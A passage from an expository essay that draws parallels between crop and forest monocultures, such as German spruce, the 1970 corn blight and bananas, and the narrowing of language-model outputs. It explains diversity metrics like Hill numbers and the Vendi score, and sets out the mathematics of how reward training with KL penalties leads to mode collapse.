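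The official statistics also don't separate pure from mixed stands well. Riedel reports that 75 percent of spruce forest is mixed, but the inventory counts a stand as mixed once other species make up a tenth of its basal area, the combined cross-section of its trunks. A stand that is nine-tenths spruce therefore counts as mixed, though it would offer a beetle almost as many hosts as a pure one.

Broadleaf trees have suffered too. The Thünen Institute's *Insufficient rain for tree recovery* (2025) reports that 51 percent of oaks in the 2024 crown survey had lost more than a quarter of their foliage. Insects, mildew and a late frost all contributed. Spruce seemed to improve slightly that year, partly because young trees had replaced dead ones in the sample. In Baden-Württemberg, the record-hot summer of 2026 affected beech most. The Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Verschnaufpause vorbei* (2026) reports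 that the average beech there was missing 34.9 percent of its leaves, 7.2 percentage points more than the year before, while spruce had hardly changed when the survey ended in August.

This damage to beech and oak suggests that spruce was not the only problem, and it strengthens the case for mixing species. Spruce died mainly between 2018 and 2020, oak had a bad year in 2024, and beech had one in 2026. An owner with all three would have had losses in each period but would probably never have lost most of the forest at once.

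By some measures, German forests as a whole recovered sooner than their spruce. After 2017 the forests released more carbon than they absorbed, but by 2025 they were a net sink again, absorbing 19.3 million tonnes of CO₂ equivalents more than they emitted, according to a preliminary estimate in the German Environment Agency's *Greenhouse gas data reveals the need for fresh momentum in climate action* (2026). The sink was still smaller than before 2018, and it had recovered partly because few damaged trees were left to fell. The Thünen Institute noted in *The land use sector will remain a source of emissions* (2026) that owners had largely finished clearing the dead spruce by early 2026.

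In *Modelling past and future impacts of droughts on tree mortality*, Anders, Hetzer and colleagues (2025) fitted statistical models to past spruce deaths and simulated the years to 2070. The models produced repeated die-offs as bad as the one in 2020 or worse, but the timing and size of these die-offs differed between models.

### Experiments with mixed and single-species stands

To test how mixing tree species affects a forest, researchers have to plant experimental forests. The largest such experiment is BEF-China, in subtropical south-east China. In 2009 and 2010, researchers laid out 566 plots, each with 400 seedlings of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 24 native species. They randomly assigned the number of species in each plot and the position of each tree, as *Ant dominance may mask effects of tree diversity on carcass decomposition* describes.

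A plot with many species is more likely to include an exceptionally productive one, so mixtures could do well even if mixing itself had no effect. In one part of the experiment, described in *Herbivore and pathogen effects on tree growth are additive*, the researchers therefore randomly divided the species in the plots with the most species into smaller and smaller groups that did not overlap. Every level of diversity then included the same species, in different combinations.

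Productivity and carbon storage roughly doubled from plots with one species to plots with many, and the benefit grew over the first eight years, according to the overview *The global significance of biodiversity science in China*. Growth was also steadier from year to year in plots with more species. *Species richness stabilizes productivity via asynchrony and drought-tolerance diversity*, which covers ten years of data from the plots, found that this was mainly because different species had their good and bad years at different times, which amounts to a lower ρ in the formula for shared losses. The steadier plots also grew more wood, so the owner of such a forest would not have had to choose between yield and safety.

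These were young broadleaf trees in a wet subtropical climate, and after ten years they had grown taller than 10 metres in only a quarter of the plots. An old spruce forest might behave differently. *Effect of diversity on growth, mortality, and loss of resilience* offers some support from a planted tropical forest, where deaths rose more in monocultures than in mixtures during three dry years.

European experiments on drought have had less consistent results. *Multiyear Drought Strengthens Positive and Negative Functional Diversity Effects on Tree Growth* uses cores from 948 trees at nine young experiments across Europe with one to six species. The number of neighbouring species did not affect how much a single drought year reduced a tree's growth. Having neighbours with different ways of handling water helped when the drought was short, but hurt when it lasted longer into the growing season.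 Over consecutive dry years, the effects became stronger and depended on the site.

Some mixtures helped little or not at all. In the sapling experiment in *Species identity and neighbor size surpass the impact of tree species diversity*, mixed groups resisted drought no better than single-species groups, and the choice of species mattered more than mixing. *Triple-isotope analysis in tree-ring cellulose suggests only moderate effects of tree species* reports that mixing had little or no effect on the drought sensitivity of silver fir and Douglas fir. Mixing can also help one species at another's expense. In the plantation studied in *Early overyielding in a mixed deciduous forest*, maples growing with lime had about 1.8 times the trunk cross-section of maples growing only with other maples. Lime and hornbeam grew better among their own species, with about 1.4 times the cross-section they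 had in mixtures, and oak grew equally well either way.

The evidence on insects is more favourable to mixing. In 2021 the forest ecologist Hervé Jactel and colleagues pooled more than 600 comparisons of insect damage in mixed and pure stands, and found less damage on average in the mixed ones. The benefit was mainly against insects that feed on one or a few kinds of tree, since insects with broader diets can move to the neighbouring species. It was clearest when the mixed trees were only distantly related.

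The spruce bark beetle specializes in spruce, so growing spruce among beech should do more to limit beetles than to protect the trees from drought. Because the German outbreak involved both drought and beetles, it is hard to estimate how many spruces mixed planting would have saved.

### The corn blight of 1970

A labour-saving practice led to the southern corn leaf blight epidemic, which spread across the United States in a single growing season and destroyed about 15 percent of the country's corn, a loss of roughly a billion dollars.

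American farmers mostly grew hybrid corn, which seed companies produced by crossing two inbred lines. To keep the mother line from pollinating itself, the companies hired large crews every summer to pull off its tassels, which carry the pollen. In the 1950s companies began using a mother line with Texas cytoplasm, which made the tassels sterile. Cytoplasm is the part of a cell outside the nucleus. It contains the energy-producing mitochondria, which have a few genes of their own and which a corn plant inherits from its mother. The father line contributed a gene that made the farmer's crop fertile again.

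By 1970 about 85 percent of American corn had Texas cytoplasm. The hybrids still differed in their nuclear genes, which control most of the traits farmers compared when buying seed, such as height, ripening date and yield. So a farmer could plant several brands and reasonably believe this spread the risk.

Breeders in the Philippines had warned in the early 1960s that corn with Texas cytoplasm was unusually prone to leaf blight. American breeders saw no such problem at home and kept using it. Then a new strain of the fungus, race T, appeared. It produced a toxin that disabled the mitochondria of corn with Texas cytoplasm and left other corn almost unharmed. In the 1980s molecular biologists found that the same mitochondrial gene caused both the sterile pollen and the sensitivity to the toxin, so breeders could not have bred out the weakness while keeping the sterility.

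The blight was in Florida early in 1970. The season was warm and wet, and by summer wind had carried the spores through the Gulf states and into the Corn Belt. Some southern farmers lost more than half their crop. The national average yield fell from 85.9 bushels an acre in 1969 to 72.4 in 1970, although the weather caused some of the drop.

Yields recovered to 88.1 bushels in 1971 and reached 97.0 in 1972. Seed companies had kept parent lines with normal cytoplasm. They grew extra seed over the winter in Hawaii and other warm places, and went back to removing tassels by hand. Resistant seed was short in 1971, so many farmers had to plant susceptible corn or a blend, but the weather that year was less favourable to the fungus. By 1972 most of the crop had normal cytoplasm again.

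After the epidemic, a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences studied other crops and called them "impressively uniform genetically and impressively vulnerable". The corn case also shows that visible variety is a poor guide to shared risk. Similarly, AI models that differ in style may still make the same errors.

### Potatoes and bananas

The blight that reached Ireland in 1845 did far more harm. Farmers grow potatoes from pieces of tuber, so all plants of one variety are clones. Poor Irish families relied heavily on one variety, the Lumper. The blight, caused by a fungus-like organism, destroyed at least a third of the crop in 1845 and about three-quarters in 1846. Around a million people died and more than a million emigrated. Other potato varieties caught the disease too, and it spread through much of Europe. Ireland suffered most because about three million people ate little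 else and the British government's relief was inadequate, so having another food would have helped more than planting several kinds of potato.

Until the 1950s, banana exporters sold mainly one variety, the Gros Michel, which is a clone. A soil fungus that causes Panama disease killed the plants and stayed in the ground for decades. Companies kept moving to fresh land, and switched to the resistant Cavendish only when suitable land became scarce. The Cavendish is also a clone, and a newer strain of the fungus kills it. That strain had reached South America by 2019.

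### Why growers still plant one kind

A uniform crop ripens all at once, suits the same machines and gives buyers what they expect. Wegler and colleagues note that spruce is cheaper to manage than a mixed stand, and Riedel notes that German sawmills are mostly set up for conifer trunks 20 to 40 centimetres thick. An owner who plants oak and beech may wait longer for a harvest that fewer mills buy.

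The risk can also be worth taking. If an epidemic like that of 1970 took 15 percent of the corn once every 25 years, the average loss would be 0.6 percent of the crop a year. A uniform hybrid that yielded 2 percent more would easily make up for that. But this average is no help to people who could not survive the bad year, as in Ireland. It also leaves out the harm to neighbours, since each farmer who plants a susceptible variety gives the disease another field to spread from but bears only part of the resulting loss.

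Replacing one uniform crop with another is often easier than diversifying. German forestry companies favour Douglas fir, a fast-growing North American conifer, and Riedel reports that its stock rose by 32 percent between 2012 and 2022. Clean Energy Wire's *Germany to “future-proof” its increasingly fragile forests* (2026) reports that the Wald-Allianz researchers found native trees were generally better adapted to the changing climate. In Baden-Württemberg, Douglas fir's needle loss reached a record in 2026.

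### Breeding reserves and seed banks

Plant breeders reduce the danger by keeping varieties that nobody wants to grow. In the 1970s, when grassy stunt virus was damaging rice in Asia, scientists at the International Rice Research Institute screened more than 6,000 samples and found useful resistance in only one, a wild rice from India. They bred the resistance into varieties that farmers planted across the region.

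Seed banks store such samples in the cold, and many send duplicates to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which opened in the Norwegian Arctic in 2008 and holds more than a million seed samples. In 2015, an agricultural research centre that had lost access to its seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian war made the first withdrawal from the vault. It used the seeds to rebuild its collection in Lebanon and Morocco.

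A stored sample helps only if it contains the right resistance and breeders have time to use it. The corn companies recovered quickly because they already had finished parent lines without the weakness. Rice breeders had to cross a wild plant with cultivated rice over several generations. Cultivated bananas have almost no seeds, which makes them harder to store as samples and to breed.

Trees take the longest to replace, because a forest owner who replants a dead spruce stand with other species next spring will still wait decades for large trees. Riedel reports that 91 percent of young stands in Germany had regenerated naturally rather than been planted, so the next forest depends heavily on which nearby trees are still alive to produce seed.

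## How diversity is measured in forests and in model outputs

In Germany's forest inventory, "mixed" describes both an even blend of beech, oak and spruce and a stand that is nine-tenths spruce. A claim that a model's answers have become "less diverse" can be just as imprecise. Ecologists have formulas that distinguish such cases, and AI researchers have adapted these formulas to text.

### From counting species to the effective number

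The simplest measure is a count of species. A stand with four species, each making up a quarter of the trees, has a count of four, and so does a stand with 97 percent spruce and 1 percent each of three other species.

Shannon entropy also uses each species' share of the trees, pᵢ:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Shannon entropy (H) measures how uncertain a person would be about the species of a tree picked at random. The even stand has an entropy of 1.39 and the spruce stand 0.17. Entropy is hard to read as an amount of diversity because doubling the number of equally common species from four to eight raises it only by half, from 1.39 to 2.08. Ecologists therefore calculate e^H, which gives 4 for four equally common species and 8 for eight. This is called the effective number, the number of equally common, wholly distinct kinds that would give the measured diversity. It is 4.0 for the even stand and about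 1.2 for the spruce stand.

In 1973 the ecologist Mark Hill published a whole family of effective numbers, now called Hill numbers:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

When q is 0, D is the number of species. The formula is undefined at q = 1, but D approaches e^H as q approaches 1. When q is 2, D is 1/Σpᵢ², where Σpᵢ² is the chance that two trees picked at random belong to the same species. A higher q gives rare species less weight.

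| Stand | q = 0 | q = 1 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% each of four species | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 97% spruce, 1% each of three others | 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 90% spruce, 10% beech | 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The choice of q can reverse a ranking. By species count (q = 0), the stand with 97 percent spruce is twice as diverse as the one with 90 percent, but at q = 1 and q = 2 it is less diverse. In *Entropy and Diversity* (2020), the mathematician Tom Leinster calls q a "viewpoint parameter". A botanist trying to save rare trees might use 0, while an owner worried about bark beetles would want a higher value, because he mostly cares how much of the stand is spruce. Similarly, rare answers matter more to someone who samples a model a thousand times than to someone who asks once.

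### The Vendi score

Hill numbers are calculated from the relative abundances of species, but texts aren't naturally divided into species. Two long answers almost never match word for word, so counting the different answers would usually just give the total number of answers. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out another shortcoming, which is that Hill numbers treat all species as completely dissimilar. Spruce mixed with fir would score the same as spruce mixed with oak in the same proportions, although insect damage falls most clearly when the mixed trees are only distantly related.

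Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, replaced species shares with similarities. The user chooses a function that gives each pair of outputs a similarity, from 1 for identical to 0 for wholly different, and puts the similarities for n outputs in an n-by-n table. After dividing the table by n, the user finds its eigenvalues, λᵢ. Roughly speaking, each eigenvalue is the share of the collection that lies along one independent direction of variation. The eigenvalues add up to 1, so they can take the place of species shares in the entropy formula:

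Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For two outputs with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.8, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the effective number is about 1.4, the same as for the stand of 90 percent spruce and 10 percent beech. The effective number falls from 2 when s is 0 to 1 when s is 1.

Measured diversity depends on what the user counts as similar. The American corn crop of 1970 was diverse by brand, but its vulnerability to the blight depended on cytoplasm. By that measure, 85 percent of the crop was one type and 15 percent was the other, an effective number of about 1.5 types.

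The Vendi score also depends on sample size. Two outputs with a similarity of 0.8 have a score of 1.4, but sixteen outputs, each with a similarity of 0.8 to all the others, have a score of 2.7. So researchers can compare two models' scores only if they took the same number of outputs from each.

### Wording, meaning and contradiction

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) calculated three measures besides the Vendi score from 16 answers to each prompt. Each measure can change without the others.

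Expectation-adjusted distinct n-grams (EAD) measures variety of wording. An n-gram is a sequence of n words or pieces of words, and Karouzos and colleagues used lengths from one to five. If the answers contain T sequences of a given length, of which U are different, and the model's vocabulary has V entries, then

EAD = U / (V × [1 − ((V − 1)/V)^T])

The denominator is the expected number of different sequences in T random draws. An older score, Distinct, divides U by T. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (2022), which introduced EAD, showed that Distinct falls as texts get longer, even when the writing is no more repetitive, because longer texts repeat common words more often.

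Neither score measures meaning. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (Tevet and Berant, 2020) gives five replies to someone who asks what they missed in the first 20 minutes, including "Not much" and "It was pretty dull". The words differ, but all five replies mean that nothing happened. Wording can even become more varied while meanings become more alike. Karouzos and colleagues found that in one model's stories, EAD rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while a measure of semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

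That measure of semantic diversity, or difference in meaning, uses sentence embeddings. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Researchers average the distances between all pairs of answers. This average is easy to compute, but it rises only slightly with each added kind of answer after the first few. In a large sample with m equally common, wholly distinct kinds, it is 1 − 1/m, which is 0.5 for two kinds, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. The Vendi score would be 2, 4 and 8. Karouzos and colleagues calculate both measures from the same embeddings so, as they note, agreement between the two is not independent confirmation.

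Their last measure uses a natural language inference (NLI) model, which estimates whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each pair of answers, the researchers subtract the probability of contradiction from the probability that one follows from the other. They then subtract the average result from 1. A score near 0 means the answers imply one another, a score near 1 means they are logically unrelated, and a higher score means they tend to conflict. This can reveal disagreement between answers that have similar embeddings because they are about the same thing. But a high score could come from a real range of opinions or from a model that contradicts itself about facts. The method also matches sentences by position, so two answers that make the same points in a different order may look unrelated.

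### Counting answers a user would find different

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025), in *NoveltyBench*, returned to a method like counting species. They treat two answers as different if a user who has read one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers this way and used 1,000 of them to train a classifier. To score a model, they take ten answers to a prompt, use the classifier to sort them into groups, and count the groups.

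The classifier agreed with the human labels on 79 of the 100 remaining pairs. If it wrongly separated a fifth of equivalent pairs, independently each time, it would sort ten equivalent answers into about two groups on average. A low score on this benchmark is therefore stronger evidence of repetition than its exact value suggests. Like a species count, the score also ignores how common each group is, so nine copies of one answer and one of another score the same as five of each.

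A second score combines novelty with quality. Later answers count for less, because the user is assumed to have an 80 percent chance of asking for another after each one, and an answer equivalent to an earlier one counts for nothing. Ten different answers, each rated 10 out of 10 for quality, score 10. Ten equivalent answers of the same quality score about 2.2, less than ten different answers each rated 5 would.

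### Diversity among good answers

Random text would score well on most of these measures. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found that random sets of sentences can look diverse in both wording and content, and concluded that diversity should be judged together with quality.

Bad answers can make a model look diverse, so one solution is to discard them before measuring diversity. In *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) asked models to write programs that took a given kind of input, but left open what the programs did with it. They ran each program on test inputs, discarded it if it crashed or returned nothing, and treated two programs as the same if they gave identical results on every test. Their measure of "effective semantic diversity" is the number of distinct working programs divided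 by the number the model wrote. Base models can look the most diverse by embedding distance even when few of their programs run.

Shypula and colleagues also use a pairwise version, which oddly counts a working program and a broken one as a diverse pair. Five identical working programs and five broken ones would score 25 out of 45 pairs, or 0.56, while ten identical working programs would score 0. Their simpler count gives 0.1 in both cases. For stories, they use a different formula that multiplies the quality scores of the two texts, so a pair scores 0 if either text has a quality score of 0.

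Karouzos and colleagues compare the semantic diversity of all 16 answers to a prompt with that of the correct ones. If only the diversity of all answers falls during training, the model has mostly stopped making varied mistakes. If both fall, its correct answers have also become less varied. A limitation is that measuring diversity among correct answers requires at least two per prompt, so a weak model's score comes mainly from questions that are easy for it.

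Which differences are useful also depends on the request. In *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization*, Jain, Lanchantin and colleagues (2025) sort requests into eight types. Answers to "How many divisors does 196 have?" should differ only in the solution method, while riddles should differ in their creative elements. A plain question with one correct answer needs no variety, so a low diversity score is desirable there.

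### Within one model and between models

Ecologists measure diversity at more than one scale. *Succession of Ephemeral Secondary Forests and Their Limited Role for the Conservation*, a study of young tropical forest, reports Hill numbers for single sites (alpha diversity) and for many plots pooled (gamma diversity). Dividing gamma by alpha gives beta diversity, the effective number of distinct sites. *How to partition diversity* (2014) extends the method to kinds that partly resemble each other, so it can be used for text.

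If each model is a site and its outputs are the trees, alpha measures diversity within one model and beta measures diversity between models. When ten models each always name one favourite novel, and no two name the same one, alpha is 1 and beta is 10. If all ten instead pick at random from the same ten novels, alpha is 10 and beta is 1. Gamma is 10 in both cases, so a researcher who reported only gamma would miss the difference.

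Gamma also depends on how much each model contributes to the pool. Suppose each of the ten models names a different novel, but 91 percent of users ask the same model and 1 percent ask each of the others. Weighting the models equally gives an effective number of 10, while weighting them by their share of users gives 1.6. Foresters likewise have to choose whether to weight stands equally or by area.

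### Temperature, length and the choice of embedding

A model generates text by repeatedly choosing the next word, or piece of a word, at random according to the probabilities it assigns. Sampling temperature, T, changes those probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1. If a model gives three one-word answers probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent, their effective number is 2.2 at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the probabilities become 91, 7 and 2 percent, and the effective number falls to 1.4 without any retraining.

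Raising the temperature can produce errors as well as new ideas. Tevet and Berant had a model end a story about a fire next door. At 0.25 it mostly wrote "It was a fire", and at 1.1 it produced nonsense such as "It turned out to be a mechanic". Today's models write far better, but very high temperatures still mix errors with variety, which is a reason to measure quality alongside diversity.

Karouzos and colleagues sampled all their models at a temperature of 0.6, although the recommended temperature for the base model is 1.0. The base model's semantic diversity was 11 percent lower at their settings than at the recommended ones, a much smaller drop than post-training caused. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of temperature, because they also changed top-p, a setting that excludes the least likely words. The recommended top-p excludes more of them, which would offset some of the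 effect of the higher temperature.

They also argue that answer length does not explain their results, because two of their tasks had answers averaging about 140 words, yet one had twice the semantic diversity of the other. But this compares tasks, with all the models averaged together, so it can't rule out that one model looks more or less diverse than another on the same task because its answers are longer.

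How well a diversity measure works also depends on the embedding model. *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (Su, Wegmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 measures on collections of 10,000 items that varied in the number of categories, how evenly items were spread among them, or how different the categories were. Average pairwise distance detected changes in both the number of categories and evenness poorly with one embedding model and reasonably well with another. With a third, it did well only on evenness. Embeddings that capture writing style could not detect changes in topic at all.

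Su and colleagues advise against using average pairwise distance, the most common measure of this kind. On Wikipedia sentences, its average correlation with the true order of diversity was about half what it had been on simulated data. The Vendi score did better, averaging 0.77, and Graph Entropy averaged 0.88. Ten thousand sentences on many topics are very different from 16 answers to one prompt, so this ranking may not hold for model outputs. It is still a good reason to look for findings that hold up under several measures.

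### Agreement with human judgment

Tevet and Berant asked people to write five responses that differed in content, then to choose one and rephrase it five times. Other people rated the diversity of each set. When the task was to continue a three-word prompt, human ratings correlated at 0.78 with whether the content varied. The best embedding measure reached 0.68 and Distinct only 0.33. Distinct did better than people at detecting changes in temperature, which suggests that temperature mostly changed the wording. Writing quality biased human ratings in pilot tests. People gave varied but badly written sets low marks for diversity, so the researchers had to tell raters to ignore quality.

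In a newer test by Jain and colleagues, people judged whether 105 pairs of GPT-4o answers were meaningfully different. Embedding distance correlated at 0.78 with the majority's judgment, a vocabulary measure at 0.63 and the NoveltyBench classifier at 0.60. Language models did best, at 0.90 to 0.94, when the researchers told them which differences mattered for each type of request. But the researchers had used the same list of differences to generate some of the pairs, which probably made the test easier for the language models.

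### Why scores for separate outputs cannot show lost variety

Developers usually judge a model by scoring each output and taking the average. If the model gives answer y with probability p(y), and the answer's score is s(y), the average is

Σ p(y) × s(y)

Ten different poems that each score 8 have an average of 8, and so does one of those poems repeated ten times. If one of the ten scores 9 instead, replacing the others with copies of it raises the average. This is true however good the scorer is, because the scorer rates each output separately. Beckmann's coloured nails had the same limitation, since a spruce stand and a mixed stand with trees of the same sizes would have produced the same count.

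Detecting repetition takes at least two outputs for the same prompt. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, calculate the chance that two of a model's answers match, which is the Σpᵢ² from the Hill number with q = 2. They divide it by the same chance for human answers. A ratio of 2 means the model offers half as many effective choices as people do, and a ratio below 1 means it is more varied than people. The comparison with human answers gives researchers a target, which a diversity score alone does not.

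Most tests do not collect the data needed to measure diversity. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 67 papers that introduced benchmarks at two AI conferences and found that over 90 percent judged models on a single or best output. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a case in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five rounds of testing while output diversity fell to less than a sixth of its starting level. The account is second-hand and does not explain how diversity was calculated, but the result is mathematically unsurprising.

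Some common tests score a set of answers together. One is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Suppose one model has a 50 percent chance of solving any question on each attempt, and another always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. Both average 50 percent accuracy, but the first model's pass@10 is 99.9 percent, while the second's is still 50 percent. Pass@k can therefore reveal a loss of variety when that variety would have led to a correct answer, but it cannot be used for poems or advice, which have no correct answer to check.

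## Why reward maximization narrows a model's outputs

Training on scores raises a model's average score, which it can do by making lower-scoring answers less likely. Suppose a model answers a request with A 50 percent of the time, B 30 percent and C 20 percent, and the reward model scores these answers 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. The average reward is 0.86. Shifting probability from B or C to A always raises the average, which reaches its maximum of 1.0 when the model gives only A.

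In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that, for any number of possible answers, a model that maximizes expected reward and nothing else gives only top-scoring answers, even if the next best is barely worse. When several answers tie for the top score, any mixture of them has the same average reward, so the reward alone does not determine how varied the model's answers will be.

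### The KL penalty and its optimum

Developers often add a KL penalty, partly to stop the model from exploiting flaws in the reward model or losing its grammar. It measures how far the trained model, π, has moved from the reference model, π_ref, which is the model as it was before this stage:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(y|x) × ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

Here x is the request and y an answer. The penalty is zero if the probabilities have not changed. Training now aims for the highest value of

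Σ π(y|x) × r(x,y) − β × KL(π‖π_ref)

where r(x,y) is the reward. The best possible model is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best, solve the formula for the reward, which gives r(x,y) = β ln(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x). Putting that into the training objective turns it into

β ln Z(x) − β × KL(π‖π*)

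as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) also shows. Nothing the model does can change β ln Z(x). A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π*.

For the three answers above, the formula gives these results:

| | A | B | C | Effective number | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
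| Before training | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 0.86 |
| β = 1 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 2.6 | 0.88 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| β = 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

At β = 0.1 the model keeps a small probability of giving B or C because dropping them would increase the penalty more than the reward. Giving only A would bring a reward of 1.0 and a penalty of 0.069, for a total of 0.931. The mixture in the table brings a reward of 0.982 and a penalty of 0.043, for a total of 0.939.

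The penalty does encourage variety, but only weakly. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) splits the negative of the KL divergence into the entropy of the model's answers plus a term that favours answers to which the reference model gives high probability. Doubling the effective number of answers raises the entropy by ln 2, or 0.69. If the other term stays the same, this adds as much to the objective as 0.07 of reward at β = 0.1, and 0.0007 at β = 0.001. The penalty would become a pure entropy bonus if the reference model gave every text the same probability (*Aligning language models with human preferences*, 2024), but such a model would write gibberish.

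*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because every answer that was possible before training keeps some probability. The formula does keep these probabilities above zero, but they can be too small to matter when sampling the model. At β = 0.001, answer C keeps a probability of about 1 in 10^174.

### How much the reward gaps matter

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that lost diversity is what this kind of training aims for, and would appear even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimization. They compare the odds of two answers, which removes Z(x):

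π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × exp((r(A) − r(B))/β)

Each increase in the reward gap between two answers multiplies the odds in favour of the better one. At β = 0.001, which they describe as a commonly used value, a gap of 0.1 multiplies those odds by more than 10^43. Some developers use no penalty at all. Karouzos and colleagues report that the Think models of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, were trained without one in the reinforcement learning stage.

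Real training runs usually stop long before they reach the optimum. When GX-Chen and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on chat requests with two ordinary reinforcement learning methods, the average number of distinct answers fell from 4.01 to 3.96 with one method and to 3.88 with the other. Both changes were well within the margin of error. The formula gives the direction of training but is little help in predicting how far a particular model will move.

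Reward training can even make a model more varied. Suppose C, the rarest answer at the start, scored 1.0 and A only 0.6. At a β of about 0.44, all three answers would become almost equally common, and the effective number of answers would rise from 2.8 to 3.0. At β = 0.1, C would make up 80 percent of outputs and the effective number would fall to 1.8. GX-Chen and colleagues simulated a similar case, in which the better of two good answers started out less likely. Under the formula, the model's preference would switch to the better answer at β = 0.132, and in their simulation it switched between 0.15 and 0.10.

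So narrowing is strongest when differences in reward are large compared with β, and it begins immediately if the reward favours what the model already tends to say.

### Right answers that all score the same

In RLVR, a right answer typically scores 1 and a wrong one 0. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 30 percent of the time, by an unusual method 2 percent of the time, and otherwise gets it wrong. Training removes the wrong answers, but the common method stays 15 times as likely as the unusual one, whatever the value of β. The model ends up using the common method about 94 percent of the time and the unusual one about 6 percent.

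GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure, because they want a model to give every high-scoring answer a high probability. A user who needs the unusual method would probably agree. But the training did not cause the imbalance, and the unusual method is three times as common as it was before, so this is not an example of optimization reducing useful variety.

In their experiment with equal rewards, the model's outputs narrowed more than the formula predicts. They asked another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to pick 1 or 2 at random, and rewarded either answer equally as long as the format was right. According to the formula, the proportion of 1s and 2s should not have changed, but in all but one of the ordinary runs the model ended up giving the same answer every time. That answer was usually 1, which the model had been more likely to give from the start. Something in training must have pushed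 the model past its optimum.

### The feedback loop in expected return

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They look at how the probabilities change while a model is learning. In ordinary training, the model learns from answers it has sampled itself, so an answer it gives often also takes part in more updates. For two answers i and j, they derive

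rate of change of ln(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

where p is an answer's current probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average. If two right answers have the same advantage, the more common one still gets the larger push. That makes it more common, and its next push is larger again.

Suppose a model initially gives one right answer 30 percent of the time, another right answer 20 percent of the time, and wrong answers the other 50 percent. Under the equation, by the time 99 percent of its answers are right, the more common right answer's share of right answers has risen from 60 percent to about 83 percent. When 99.9 percent are right, that share is about 93 percent.

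Sinha and colleagues' equation does not fully support their claim that this collapse is inevitable even when rewards are equal. If every possible answer had the same reward, all the advantages would be zero and nothing would change. The loop runs only when some answers are worse than others, and it slows down as the worse ones disappear.

Expected reward, the training objective also blamed for the narrowing, is the same for any mixture of equally rewarded answers, so it doesn't favour the popular one. The extra push toward the popular answer comes from the way ordinary gradient training increases expected reward. An earlier forum post, *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, also attributes the problem to the training update, and proposes one that can reinforce each action only by a finite amount.

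The best evidence for the loop comes from an experiment on a grid where two destinations had equal rewards, but 35 paths led to one and only 7 to the other. The researchers trained an agent with GRPO, a common method, and added an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. The agent found both destinations early on, but by the end it went to the one with more paths almost every time. If it had chosen all the paths equally often, which is the optimum for a pure entropy bonus, it would have gone there 83 percent of the time.

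A KL penalty should limit the loop, since it gives tied answers a single best mixture. Sinha and colleagues agree that the penalty works against collapse but say it needs careful tuning. Inadequate tuning may be why the models that chose between 1 and 2 settled on one number. The loop could have acted early, when many answers were still badly formatted, and the penalty may have been too weak to undo its effect before training ended.

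### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues have a different standard for what a model should do. They want it to give answers in proportion to how many people prefer them. Reward models usually rest on the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a gap in reward into a share of people:

share who prefer A to B = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))

If 51 percent of people prefer a suggestion of tea to one of coffee, tea's reward is 0.04 higher. A model that maximizes reward alone will always suggest tea. With a KL penalty of weight β and a reference model that suggests each equally often, the model suggests tea 51 percent of the time at β = 1, 60 percent at β = 0.1 and 98 percent at β = 0.01.

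The reference model adds its own bias. Suppose it suggests tea 80 percent of the time, and 70 percent of people prefer tea. At β = 1 the two sets of odds multiply, so the trained model suggests tea 90 percent of the time, which is higher than either figure. The bias can also go against the majority. If the reference model suggested tea only 30 percent of the time, the trained model would suggest it 50 percent of the time. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for cases where a minority's preference almost vanishes from the model's answers. They stress that this can happen even if the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, so better data would not prevent it.

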